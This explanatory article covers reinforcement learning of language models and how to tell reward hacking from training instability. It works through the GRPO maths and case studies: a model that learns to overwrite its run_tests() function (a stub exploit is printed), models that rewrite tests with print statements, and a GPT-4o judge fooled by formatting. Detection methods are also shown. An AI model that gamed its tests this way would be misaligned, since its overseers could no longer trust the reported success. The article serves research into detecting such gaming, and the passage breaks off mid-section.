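# When Unstable Training Looks Like Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

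## How a reinforcement learning run works and what its curves can show

In reinforcement learning, a model makes repeated attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They apply it mostly to tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. They usually use policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled outputs that scored above a baseline and lower the probability of those that scored below it. The "policy" is the model, and its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it emits.

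Reinforcement learning can go wrong in two ways. The program that assigns the score, called the verifier, may have a flaw, and the model may learn to earn reward through that flaw without doing the task. This behaviour is called an exploit, and learning one is reward hacking. Training can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the verifier, such as rounding error, too large a learning rate, data from an outdated copy of the model, or chance. Engineers usually first notice either problem as a bend or break in a training curve, and the curves can look alike in both cases.

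### One training step

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source reinforcement learning libraries, divides a training step into seven phases, which can be grouped into five stages.

1. An inference engine, which is software built to generate text quickly, takes a batch of prompts and writes several complete outputs for each. One such output is a rollout.
2. The verifier scores every rollout, for example by running tests or by comparing the final answer with the known one. The score is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
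3. The trainer compares each score with a baseline. The result, usually rescaled, is the rollout's advantage: how much better or worse it did than expected.
4. A training engine, a second piece of software, recomputes the probability of every sampled token, works out how each of the model's weights affects those probabilities, and adjusts the weights.
5. The system copies the new weights to the inference engine, and the next step samples from the changed model.

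Batch sizes vary a good deal. Hugging Face's worked example has 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all. *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts and then makes 16 weight updates on that batch. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 384 prompts with 8 rollouts each and trains for 35 steps, so its training curve has about 35 points.

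Generating rollouts takes most of the time in a run. Hugging Face estimates that one H100 (a data-centre graphics chip) needs about 3 minutes to generate 512 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 3.7 hours for 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model. Developers therefore tune the inference engine for speed and the training engine for numerical precision, so the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text (training-inference mismatch). Many systems also keep sampling while the weights change, so some rollouts are stale, meaning they were generated with weights one or more updates older than the current model's.

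### From scores to a weight update

The simplest policy-gradient rule goes by the name REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;R(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a rollout, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model writes $y$ in response to $x$, and $R(x,y)$ the reward. Training aims to increase $J$, the expected reward. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts, which the trainer estimates from the batch.

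A gradient estimate from a few hundred rollouts is noisy. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, describes the standard remedy of subtracting a baseline from each rollout's reward, such as the average reward the model earns from that starting point. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one and so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero.

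GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes its baseline from the other rollouts for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, defines the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and gives every token in the rollout that same value. Take four rollouts with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four pass, or all four fail, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The formula alone would then divide zero by zero, and *OR Else* (2026) notes the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to prevent this.

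Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages large when a group of rollouts is nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In a group of eight, a single success gets an advantage of +2.65, while four successes get +1.00 each. A lone success therefore gets the strongest reinforcement, even if it came from an exploit, because the formula doesn't account for how a rollout succeeded.

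The last ingredient limits the size of the change. When a trainer makes several updates on one batch, the model drifts away from the version that wrote the rollouts. The policy ratio measures the drift at each token:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability of token $y_t$ under the current model, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the denominator is its probability under the model that supposedly sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the plain product $\rho_t\hat A$ with

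$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two bounds and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token has become 20% more likely. For a negative advantage the cut-off comes at 20% less likely. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient alive when the ratio has moved the wrong way, so that later updates can undo the mistake. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty.

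According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but does not limit the ratio itself. The upper bound also restricts low-probability tokens more than high-probability ones. In an example from *DAPO*, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the bound at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper clipping parameter to 0.28, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* uses the same value.

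### The quantities on the dashboard

Training software logs dozens of numbers per step, but arguments about whether a run is healthy rely mostly on the following seven. The definitions follow Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, and RLinf's *Training Metrics*, a similar page for another library.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Training reward | Mean verifier score over the current batch of rollouts |
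| Held-out accuracy | Share of correct answers on problems outside the training set, at intervals of some steps |
| Loss | The negative of the objective that the trainer maximises, on the current batch |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient vector, that is, how large a change the batch calls for |
| KL divergence | Distance between the token probabilities of two models, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{other}})$ |
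| Entropy | Average spread of the next-token probabilities; near zero when the model is almost certain of each token |
| Response length | Mean tokens per rollout, often alongside the share that hit the length limit |

KL curves from two runs may measure different things. Some compare the current model with a fixed reference, usually the model at the start of training. Hugging Face's trainer logs this KL only if the loss includes a KL penalty, which it does not by default. RLinf logs an approximate KL divergence between the old and new policies, which reflects the size of recent updates but is a poor measure of how much the model has changed over the whole run.

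The training reward includes sampling noise. At a true pass rate of 0.35, the mean over 512 independent rollouts has a standard error of about 0.02. Rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, however, and if they always did, the effective sample size would be the 64 prompts and the standard error would rise to 0.06. A change of a few percentage points between steps can therefore be noise, but a jump of 25 points needs another explanation.

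Entropy and response length can change sharply even when the model isn't exploiting the reward. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in its first GRPO runs, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical, and attributes this to the upper clipping bound. Entropy and length instead grew unhealthily when the loss gave every response equal weight regardless of length, because it then penalized long stretches of gibberish too little.

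### Why the loss is no guide

In policy gradient training, a falling loss does not show that the model is improving. In ordinary supervised training it usually does, because the loss measures error on a fixed dataset. OpenAI's tutorial explains that in policy gradient training the data change whenever the model changes, and the loss does not approximate expected reward even on average. The loss is designed only so that its gradient, at the current weights, gives the right direction for the update. The tutorial concludes that "the loss function means nothing" and advises watching average reward instead, though people who come from other kinds of machine learning tend to look at the loss first.

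In GRPO, every policy ratio equals 1 before the first update on a fresh batch, provided both probabilities come from the same engine. The original formulation averages over tokens within each rollout and then over rollouts, so the objective at that point is the mean of the advantages. The advantages within each group sum to zero by construction, so the loss starts at exactly zero whether the model passes 5% of its tasks or 95%.

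Many current implementations average the loss over all tokens at once, so longer rollouts count for more. The loss then starts at the negative of the length-weighted mean advantage, and its sign depends on whether successes or failures run longer. In the earlier group with one success in four, the loss starts at −0.35 if the success is 1,000 tokens long and the failures are 500 each. If the lengths are swapped, it starts at +0.25 with the same rewards. Chris von Csefalvay's practitioner's guide, *The post-training instrument cluster* (2026), accordingly notes that this loss may rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run.

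### Shapes that raise suspicion

Experienced engineers treat three shapes in the training reward curve as signs of reward hacking: a sudden jump, early saturation near the maximum, and a rise while held-out accuracy stays flat or drops.

The jump occurs because a rewarded behaviour is reinforced more often as it becomes more frequent. Suppose an exploit passes the verifier on problems the model cannot yet solve, and appears in one rollout per thousand. A group of 8 rollouts then contains it 0.8% of the time, so a batch of 64 groups has about one such group every second step. In the other groups every rollout fails, so they contribute no gradient. At one rollout per hundred, about 5 of the 64 groups contain the exploit, and at one in ten, about 36 do. Each increase in frequency speeds up the next, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then steep. The same calculation applies to legitimate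 techniques, so one that the model discovers late would produce the same bend.

Reward can also reach its ceiling quickly either because an exploit works on every problem or because the problems are too easy. Von Csefalvay gives the example of a group whose rewards go from 0, 0, 1, 0 early in training to 1, 1, 1, 1 later, when it no longer teaches the model anything. *DAPO* reports that the share of fully solved prompts kept rising through training. Its method discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. If the plotted reward is the mean over only the groups that were kept, it can stay in the middle of the range while the model's real pass rate approaches 1.

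Von Csefalvay also treats a sudden drop in the standard deviation of reward as a frequent sign of a shortcut. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation over a whole batch is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the mean, so it adds no evidence beyond the mean. It is 0.48 at a mean of 0.35 and 0.49 at a mean of 0.60. The standard deviation within each group does add information about whether successes cluster on particular prompts, but it also falls to zero when the model legitimately solves a prompt every time.

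A gap between training reward and held-out accuracy is the most informative of the three, though it is not conclusive. The two numbers seldom come from identical settings. For example, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* trains on randomly sampled text and validates with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable token. A constant gap may reflect only that difference, but a widening gap needs another explanation. That explanation may be overfitting, in which the model memorises features of the training problems, and this can happen without any flaw in the verifier. If the held-out problems go through the same flawed verifier, an exploit raises both curves together and no gap appears.

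### One number, two unknowns

Suppose the verifier gives 1 or 0 and accepts every genuine solution. Each accepted rollout then either did the task or got through by an exploit, so the mean reward is a sum of two shares:

$$\bar R = s + e$$

where $s$ is the share of rollouts that solved the task and $e$ the share that earned reward through an exploit. Consider a run whose mean reward climbs from 0.35 to 0.60.

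| | Solved ($s$) | Exploited ($e$) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| After, if the model improved | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| After, if the model learned an exploit | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the model's real success rate falls by ten points while its mean reward rises by twenty-five. A batch of 512 rollouts has 307 passes in both endings, but only 128 of them are real in the second. Every other pair of shares that adds up to 0.60 fits equally well. A smoother or longer curve does not help separate the two shares, because each new point adds one equation and two unknowns. Changing the scoring scale does not help either. *DAPO* uses rewards of +1 and −1, so the mean becomes $2(s+e)-1$ and the same rise goes from −0.30 to +0.20.

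A drop in reward is also ambiguous. A fall from 0.60 to 0.25 could mean that the model has lost most of its ability, or that someone has fixed the verifier and revealed that the model's true success rate was 0.25 all along.

The direction of the change gives some information about its cause. Numerical faults and bad optimiser settings change the model but not the verifier, so they directly affect $s$, and the documented effect is mostly downward. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the abnormalities that other groups have reported as a continuing decline in performance, along with odd behaviour in entropy and gradient norm. A sudden rise is thus harder to blame on instability than a sudden fall, but it could still come from real learning or an exploit. Telling those two apart requires an independent measurement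 of $s$ or $e$. Held-out accuracy can provide one only if the program that grades the held-out answers does not share the verifier's flaw.

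## A real exploit: a coding model learns to overwrite its tests

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an open-source research project, built a coding task with a deliberate flaw and trained a small model on it. It checked the rollouts against the original tests, so it could measure real and exploited solutions separately, with little doubt about which rewards were real. Most of the project compares ways to prevent reward hacking, but this section is about the runs with the flaw and no prevention, and the control runs on the same problems without the flaw.

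### The flaw

The project trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on programming problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises. Each prompt contains a problem and an instruction to solve it in Python. The environment then calls `run_tests()`, which runs the problem's test cases and raises an error if any fail. If it raises no error, the solution earns 3.0. Any answer in the correct code format also earns 0.5. Nearly all answers have the right format, so almost every rollout scores either 3.5 or 0.5.

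In Python, a later definition of a function replaces an earlier one. With the flaw switched on, a model that writes its own `run_tests()` replaces the real tests, and the environment calls the model's version instead. The prompt mentions the function by name but doesn't tell the model that it can redefine it. A minimal exploit for one of the problems, finding the median of two sorted lists, could look like this:

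```python
class Solution:
    def findMedianSortedArrays(self, nums1, nums2):
        return 0.0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The first function returns zero for every input. The second does nothing, so it never raises an error, and the rollout earns 3.5. The researchers think engineers could easily make the same mistake, for instance by loading the tests before running the model's code.

For each rollout, the researchers also ran the dataset's full tests, which the model could not change, and recorded whether the answer defined the test function. They counted a rollout as reward hacking if it passed only its own version of the tests. If an answer defined the test function but passed the full tests, they counted it as correct, with an attempted hack.

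### What happened in training

The training set had 992 problems of medium and hard difficulty. The researchers had removed any problem that the untrained model solved in all 16 attempts. It solved the remaining problems about 20% of the time, and a separate set of 113 test problems about 12% of the time. They trained with GRPO for 200 steps at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and repeated each setup with three seeds.

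Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, with 256 rollouts per step, the first 80 steps would produce about 18 attempts among some 20,000 rollouts. Yet in every run the exploit took over after roughly 80 to 100 steps. The project's criterion for takeover is that hacks outnumber correct answers. Only around 20% of answers are correct, so a run can meet this criterion well before half of its rollouts use the exploit, and exploit onset in the stricter sense may come a little later. Three runs are too few to show how much the timing varies between seeds. One outsider who ran the released code reported that the result replicates, but another saw almost no reward hacking in a run without interventions.

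After training, the researchers tested the models on the 113 held-out problems, with 10 answers per problem. The models hacked in about 79% of answers. In another 14% they solved the problem and redefined the test function anyway. The remaining 7% may or may not have been correct, so the true success rate was between 14% and 21%. The table uses these figures for the two shares in the earlier formula, $\bar R = s + e$, and converts them to the project's reward scale. It assumes that every answer had the right format and that correct answers also passed the tests the model wrote for itself.

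| Test problems | Solved ($s$) | Exploited ($e$) | Implied mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.86 |
| After training with the flaw | 0.14 to 0.21 | 0.79 | 3.3 to 3.5 |

The reward nearly quadrupled, while real success rose by at most nine percentage points. In some runs, correct answers also became less common towards the end, as the model shifted from correct answers that also redefined the tests to answers that only redefined them.

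Control models trained on the same problems without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time, so GRPO on these problems did not produce the exploit unless the flaw was there to reward it. The researchers also checked that the model hadn't merely memorised a function name. The function was always called `run_tests()` during training, but at test time they picked its name at random from a list of ten that included `verify_answer`. The model overwrote whichever function the prompt mentioned.

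The model may have misunderstood what the test function was for. To check this, the researchers tried a prompt explaining that the function checks test cases and raises an error if any fails. The model still learned the exploit, but its hacking rate was about 21%, compared with 79% originally. This was a single run, so the lower rate could be chance, or a vague prompt could have caused some of the original hacking. In either case, the verifier rewarded answers that did not solve the problem.

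The rollouts are the best evidence that this was an exploit and not an instability. Anyone who reads the code can see that most of them redefine the function on which the reward depends. Some of the new functions just return, some print values without checking them, and some check invented test cases that fit the wrong solution. All of these versions earn full reward, although the original tests reject the solution. A numerical fault or an oversized update might garble a model's output, but it would be very unlikely to produce valid Python that redefines this one function on problem after problem.

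### Why a rare exploit spreads fast

GRPO's advantage formula explains much of the speed. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts for a prompt pass, each rollout receives

$$\hat A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The size of the reward makes no difference: scores of 3.5 and 0.5 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the values are:

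| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 of 16 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Suppose one of the 16 rollouts uses the exploit. If the other 15 fail, the exploit gets an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, nine rollouts pass and the exploit's advantage is 0.88. If all 15 others solve it, every rollout passes and the advantage is zero. Exploits therefore get the largest advantage on prompts that the model otherwise fails.

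A lone honest solution to a hard problem also gets 3.87, but much of what makes it correct is specific to that problem. The two lines that disable the tests work on every problem in the dataset, so an update that makes them more likely on one prompt probably makes them more likely on the others.

A simplified calculation shows how the reinforcement changes as the exploit spreads. Let one number, $z$, control the probability $q$ of using the exploit, with $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and suppose that every rollout without the exploit fails. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-q$ for a rollout that uses the exploit and $-q$ for one that doesn't. Multiplying by the advantages and averaging over the group gives

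$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial z}=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the choice that rollout $i$ made. For a group of 16 the result is 0.24 with one exploit, 0.43 with four and 0.50 with eight. A single exploit thus produces almost half of the largest possible push towards more of them. If the trainer only subtracted the mean and did not divide by the standard deviation, one exploit would produce 0.06 and eight would produce 0.25, so the rare case would have only a quarter of the maximum.

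Once most groups contain an exploit, they all push the model toward the exploit at close to full strength. The push weakens as more of the rollouts in each group use the exploit and reaches zero when all 16 do, so the exploit's share levels off after its steep rise.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tested whether scarce honest reward favours an exploit. They used a nearly identical set-up, with LeetCode problems, a test function that the model could overwrite, 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion). Unlike Qwen3-4B, both models often rewrote the tests from the first step, but most of these attempts earned little because the models wrote real checks that their own solutions failed. From about step 10 they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little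 success. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that cannot fail, and this version took over. The pattern appeared with five seeds for each model.

Wu and Tang then changed how much reward the models could earn by solving problems. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to the exploit, though the weaker Llama model did. They also capped the number of correct rollouts counted in each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the cap, the sooner the exploit took over in both models. This fits the calculation above, although Wu and Tang give the more general explanation that the model turns to whichever behaviour earns more reward.

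Training damaged Phi-4-mini's real performance more than Qwen's. After training, Phi-4-mini overwrote the tests in 99.9% of its answers to held-out LeetCode problems, and when Wu and Tang removed its access to the tests, it solved only 1.2% of the problems. It still solved 57.3% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks. A fault that broke the model's weights would likely have hurt its performance on both.

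Exploits don't always spread this easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that learning to hack one coding problem tends not to make Qwen 3 models more likely to hack others. In *Steering RL Training*, the same few lines worked on every problem and the prompt always named the function to overwrite, so the model had much less to generalise.

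### A planted bug in an arithmetic checker

An exploit also has to occur at least occasionally before training can reinforce it. A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, shows this. The model had to work out sums such as 20 − 5 + 3, and the experimenter planted a bug in the program that checked its answers. For this sum, the program accepted both the correct answer, 18, and 28, which is what you get by treating every minus sign as a plus.

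At first the bug had no effect, because the model never happened to give that wrong answer. The experimenter then made the exploit easier to find by putting the wrong number in the prompt as a hint, described as a previous attempt, along with a worked example that copied such a hint. The experimenter also lengthened the sums to eight terms, so the model made more mistakes when it did the arithmetic. Within about five training steps, the model stopped doing the arithmetic. The share of answers using the exploit rose from 0 to 1, true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0, and the checker's pass rate rose from 0.64 to 1.00.

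The exploit was obvious in the output, which contained only the hinted number. The experimenter trained probes to test whether it could also be detected from the model's internal activations. A probe is a simple classifier that, in this case, uses those activations to predict whether an answer is exploited or honest. The usual measure of its quality is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random exploited answer above a random honest one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

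| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations, averaged over the answer | AUC 0.998 |
| Size of the answer alone | AUC 0.98 |
| Probability the model gave its own output | AUC 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt, before any answer | AUC 0.565 |
| Direct comparison of the answer with the hint | 100% correct |

Comparing two numbers worked as well as the best probe and needed no training. The probe would have been more useful as an early warning, but it did little better than chance before the model began its answer. If the task is checkable, an even simpler test is to recompute the right answer independently and compare.

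The experimenter then tried to produce a less visible exploit. The checker now also required at least four lines of working, but didn't check whether they were correct. The model could have written false steps that led to the hinted number, but it almost never did. The exploit's share reached 0.06 once and fell back to zero, while true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. This shows that a flaw in the verifier may stay harmless for a whole run if the model never samples the behaviour that triggers it. However, all of these results come from single runs of one very small model, so they don't show that larger models will fail to find disguised exploits.

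In an early run of the same project, accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.16 even though the checker had no bug. The model learned to print its answer before its working, and then to drop most of the working. The checker correctly rejected the wrong answers, and the model gained nothing from the change.

### A jump that held-out questions did not catch

Unplanned exploits can look just as dramatic. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a run that trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the verifier and judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers tracked progress on SimpleQA, a different set of short factual questions, and judged accuracy on it jumped from about 5% to about 95% at around step 400. Runs with other models and reward mixtures in the same series of experiments looked normal.

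Only 6.7% of the answers judged correct contained the reference answer. That is about 6% of all answers, slightly more than the original 5%. The model had learned to format its answers with headers, bullet points and bold text, a style that GPT-4o marked as correct. This meets the same standard as the coding case, because the style is visible and repeated, it scores well, and a comparison with the reference answers exposes it. Held-out questions alone did not make the accuracy figure reliable, because the formatting could still mislead the judge.

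### A summary-length run that only resembles an exploit

People sometimes call a run "reward hacking" when it doesn't fit the definition. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The reward was $-|20-\ell|$, where $\ell$ is the length of the summary in characters, so a 20-character summary earned the maximum reward of 0. The trainer sampled 8 summaries of up to 256 tokens for each post.

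Before the run had gone through 1% of the dataset, the model was filling the entire output limit with random numbers. Every output was then the same length, about 256 characters, and received a reward of about −236. Because the rewards in each group were identical, every advantage was zero. The objective then contained only a small penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Training reduced that penalty, and the KL divergence settled around 0.05, but the reward stayed flat.

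As in the other cases, the behaviour is easy to see and it repeats, and the output isn't a summary. But it scores far below the −80 that even a clumsy 100-character summary would earn. The model had collapsed into a state that the reward signal could not correct, rather than exploiting a flaw in the reward. There was a flaw, since the reward measured only length and any 20 random characters would have earned the maximum, but the model never learned to exploit it.

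## A collapse traced to the gap between training and inference engines

Unlike the summary-writing run, some runs collapse for reasons unrelated to the reward. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four such collapses at ByteDance. Each run used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on tasks where the model calls a tool partway through its answer, reads the result and continues. Every step used 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶. Training went well for a while, then the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed.

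Liu and colleagues first worked through the common explanations, but none of the standard fixes helped. Runs crashed whether they made one update on all 1,024 rollouts or four updates on mini-batches of 256. Four updates can let the model drift too far from the version that wrote the rollouts, but this can't happen with a single update, so drift could not explain the single-update crashes. The researchers concluded that the trouble probably lay below the algorithm, in the two engines that generate the text and compute the updates.

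Four failures without a healthy control cannot prove that. The researchers have also revised their post since September 2025, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of the figures. Still, the post gave other groups a specific possible cause to test.

### What the engines disagree about

The training-inference mismatch at a token $y_t$ is the difference between two log-probabilities, which both engines compute with the same weights and the same preceding text:

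$$\delta_t=\log\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here "train" refers to the training engine, "samp" to the inference engine that sampled the token, and "old" to the weights at the time of sampling. If the inference engine gave the token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gives it 0.45, then $\delta_t$ is −0.105. Without mismatch, $\delta_t$ is zero for every token.

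*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving a competition problem, beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two engines gave most of the words almost identical probabilities, but at "that", the training engine gave a probability of about 0.56 to a colon and a line break instead. In a training run with a smaller model, the average size of $\delta_t$ was small in every batch, but the largest values came close to 1. A size of 1 means that one engine gives the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

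The disagreement has two sources. First, inference engines and training engines implement the same mathematical operations with different kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics chip. An inference engine may use a library built for fast generation that a training engine cannot use. Second, computers round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from the left gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

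A graphics chip splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in whatever order is fastest. That order can vary from run to run. It can also depend on the batch size, because the software divides the work differently for a larger batch. So even within one engine, the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other prompts the chip handles at the same time.

The mismatch also varies with the hardware. *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a synthesis of the ByteDance post and related work, gives typical average mismatches of 0.0005 to 0.001 on Nvidia's H20 chip, 0.001 to 0.01 on the L20 and 0.01 to 1 on the A100. Liu and colleagues had been using L20s. According to Lu, a run that collapses on an L20 can become stable at once if engineers resume it from a saved copy on an H20. The code and the verifier stay the same, so switching chips is an easy way to test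 whether the arithmetic is at fault.

Lu also explains why runs with tool calls are especially prone to collapse. Tool output often looks unlike the model's own writing, and after reading it the model samples more low-probability tokens, where the two engines' probabilities differ most. The training engine may assign such a token a probability orders of magnitude lower than the sampling engine did. These tokens also affect the weights most, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This gradient is near 1 for very unlikely tokens and near zero for very likely ones.

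### A control run without mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides the control that the ByteDance runs lacked, a run with no mismatch between the training and inference engines. Its inference engine, VeXact, samples text with the same model code and kernels as the training engine, and the kernels split and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. As a result, VeXact's token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, and keeps the rest of the set-up the same.

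They began with REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no policy ratio or clipping that could hide the effect. The larger test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Mismatch tends to be larger in such models. They trained it on math problems with rollouts of up to 20,480 tokens and tested it every 20 steps on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition.

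| | vLLM before the decline | vLLM after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Validation reward (AIME 2024) | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. In a smaller pair of runs with Qwen3-1.7B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run was also less stable. In both vLLM runs, the loss and gradient norm became abnormal as the reward fell.

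This is much stronger evidence than the ByteDance crashes, because the runs in each pair differed only in the sampling engine. But each REINFORCE pair used only one seed, and the paired runs sample different text almost from the start. Chance could therefore explain some of the difference between them, though hardly a fall from 0.293 to 0.067 on the competition problems.

The validation scores are evidence against reward hacking in the VeXact run, even though its final training reward was three times that of the vLLM run. An exploit that worked only on the training problems would have widened the gap between training and validation reward, but the two rose and fell together. Training reward exceeded validation reward by 0.28 in the vLLM run before its decline, by 0.19 after it, and by 0.22 in the VeXact run.

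### GRPO fails in two different ways

Most language-model training uses GRPO or a close relative, and makes several updates on each batch. The trainer then needs the old probability of each token for the denominator of the policy ratio. It can get this number in two ways. In recomputation, the training engine evaluates the sampled text again before the first update. In bypass, the sampling engine hands over the probabilities that it used when it generated the text. The two ratios are

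$$\rho^{\text{train}}_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \rho^{\text{samp}}_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\rho^{\text{train}}_t\,e^{\delta_t}$$

The training engine computes the numerator in both cases. Without mismatch, $\delta_t$ is zero and the two ratios are equal.

The VeXact researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on math problems with all three arrangements. They used groups of 8 rollouts and mini-batches a quarter the size of the batch.

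| Arrangement | Training reward | Loss and gradient norm | KL between old and current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Stays around 0.93 | Stable | Low |
| vLLM, recomputation | Falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovers, drops again after step 1,610, near zero after step 1,665 | Gradient norm spikes only after the first decline has begun | Close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps |
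| vLLM, bypass | Falls to about 0.4 and does not reach zero | No comparable loss spike | Rises noticeably |

The researchers saw the same pattern with two more seeds. VeXact also stayed more stable than vLLM on a second math dataset and with Llama-3.2-1B. All of the GRPO runs used small models and math problems, so they don't show how large the effect is in other domains or at larger scale.

The usual training metrics were not a reliable warning of either failure. With recomputation, the reward fell for hundreds of steps while the KL divergence looked normal. With bypass, the KL rose but the loss didn't spike. A team that relied on the loss and gradient norm would have seen little besides a declining reward, and could easily have looked for the cause in the data or the verifier.

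The recomputation run also recovered part of its lost reward after step 650. Instability can therefore produce a rising reward curve without an exploit or a new skill. An engineer has to look at the curve from the beginning to recognise this kind of recovery, because the part after step 650 shows only the rise.

### Why the KL divergence looked normal

The KL estimates in these runs are averages over tokens of simple functions of the policy ratio:

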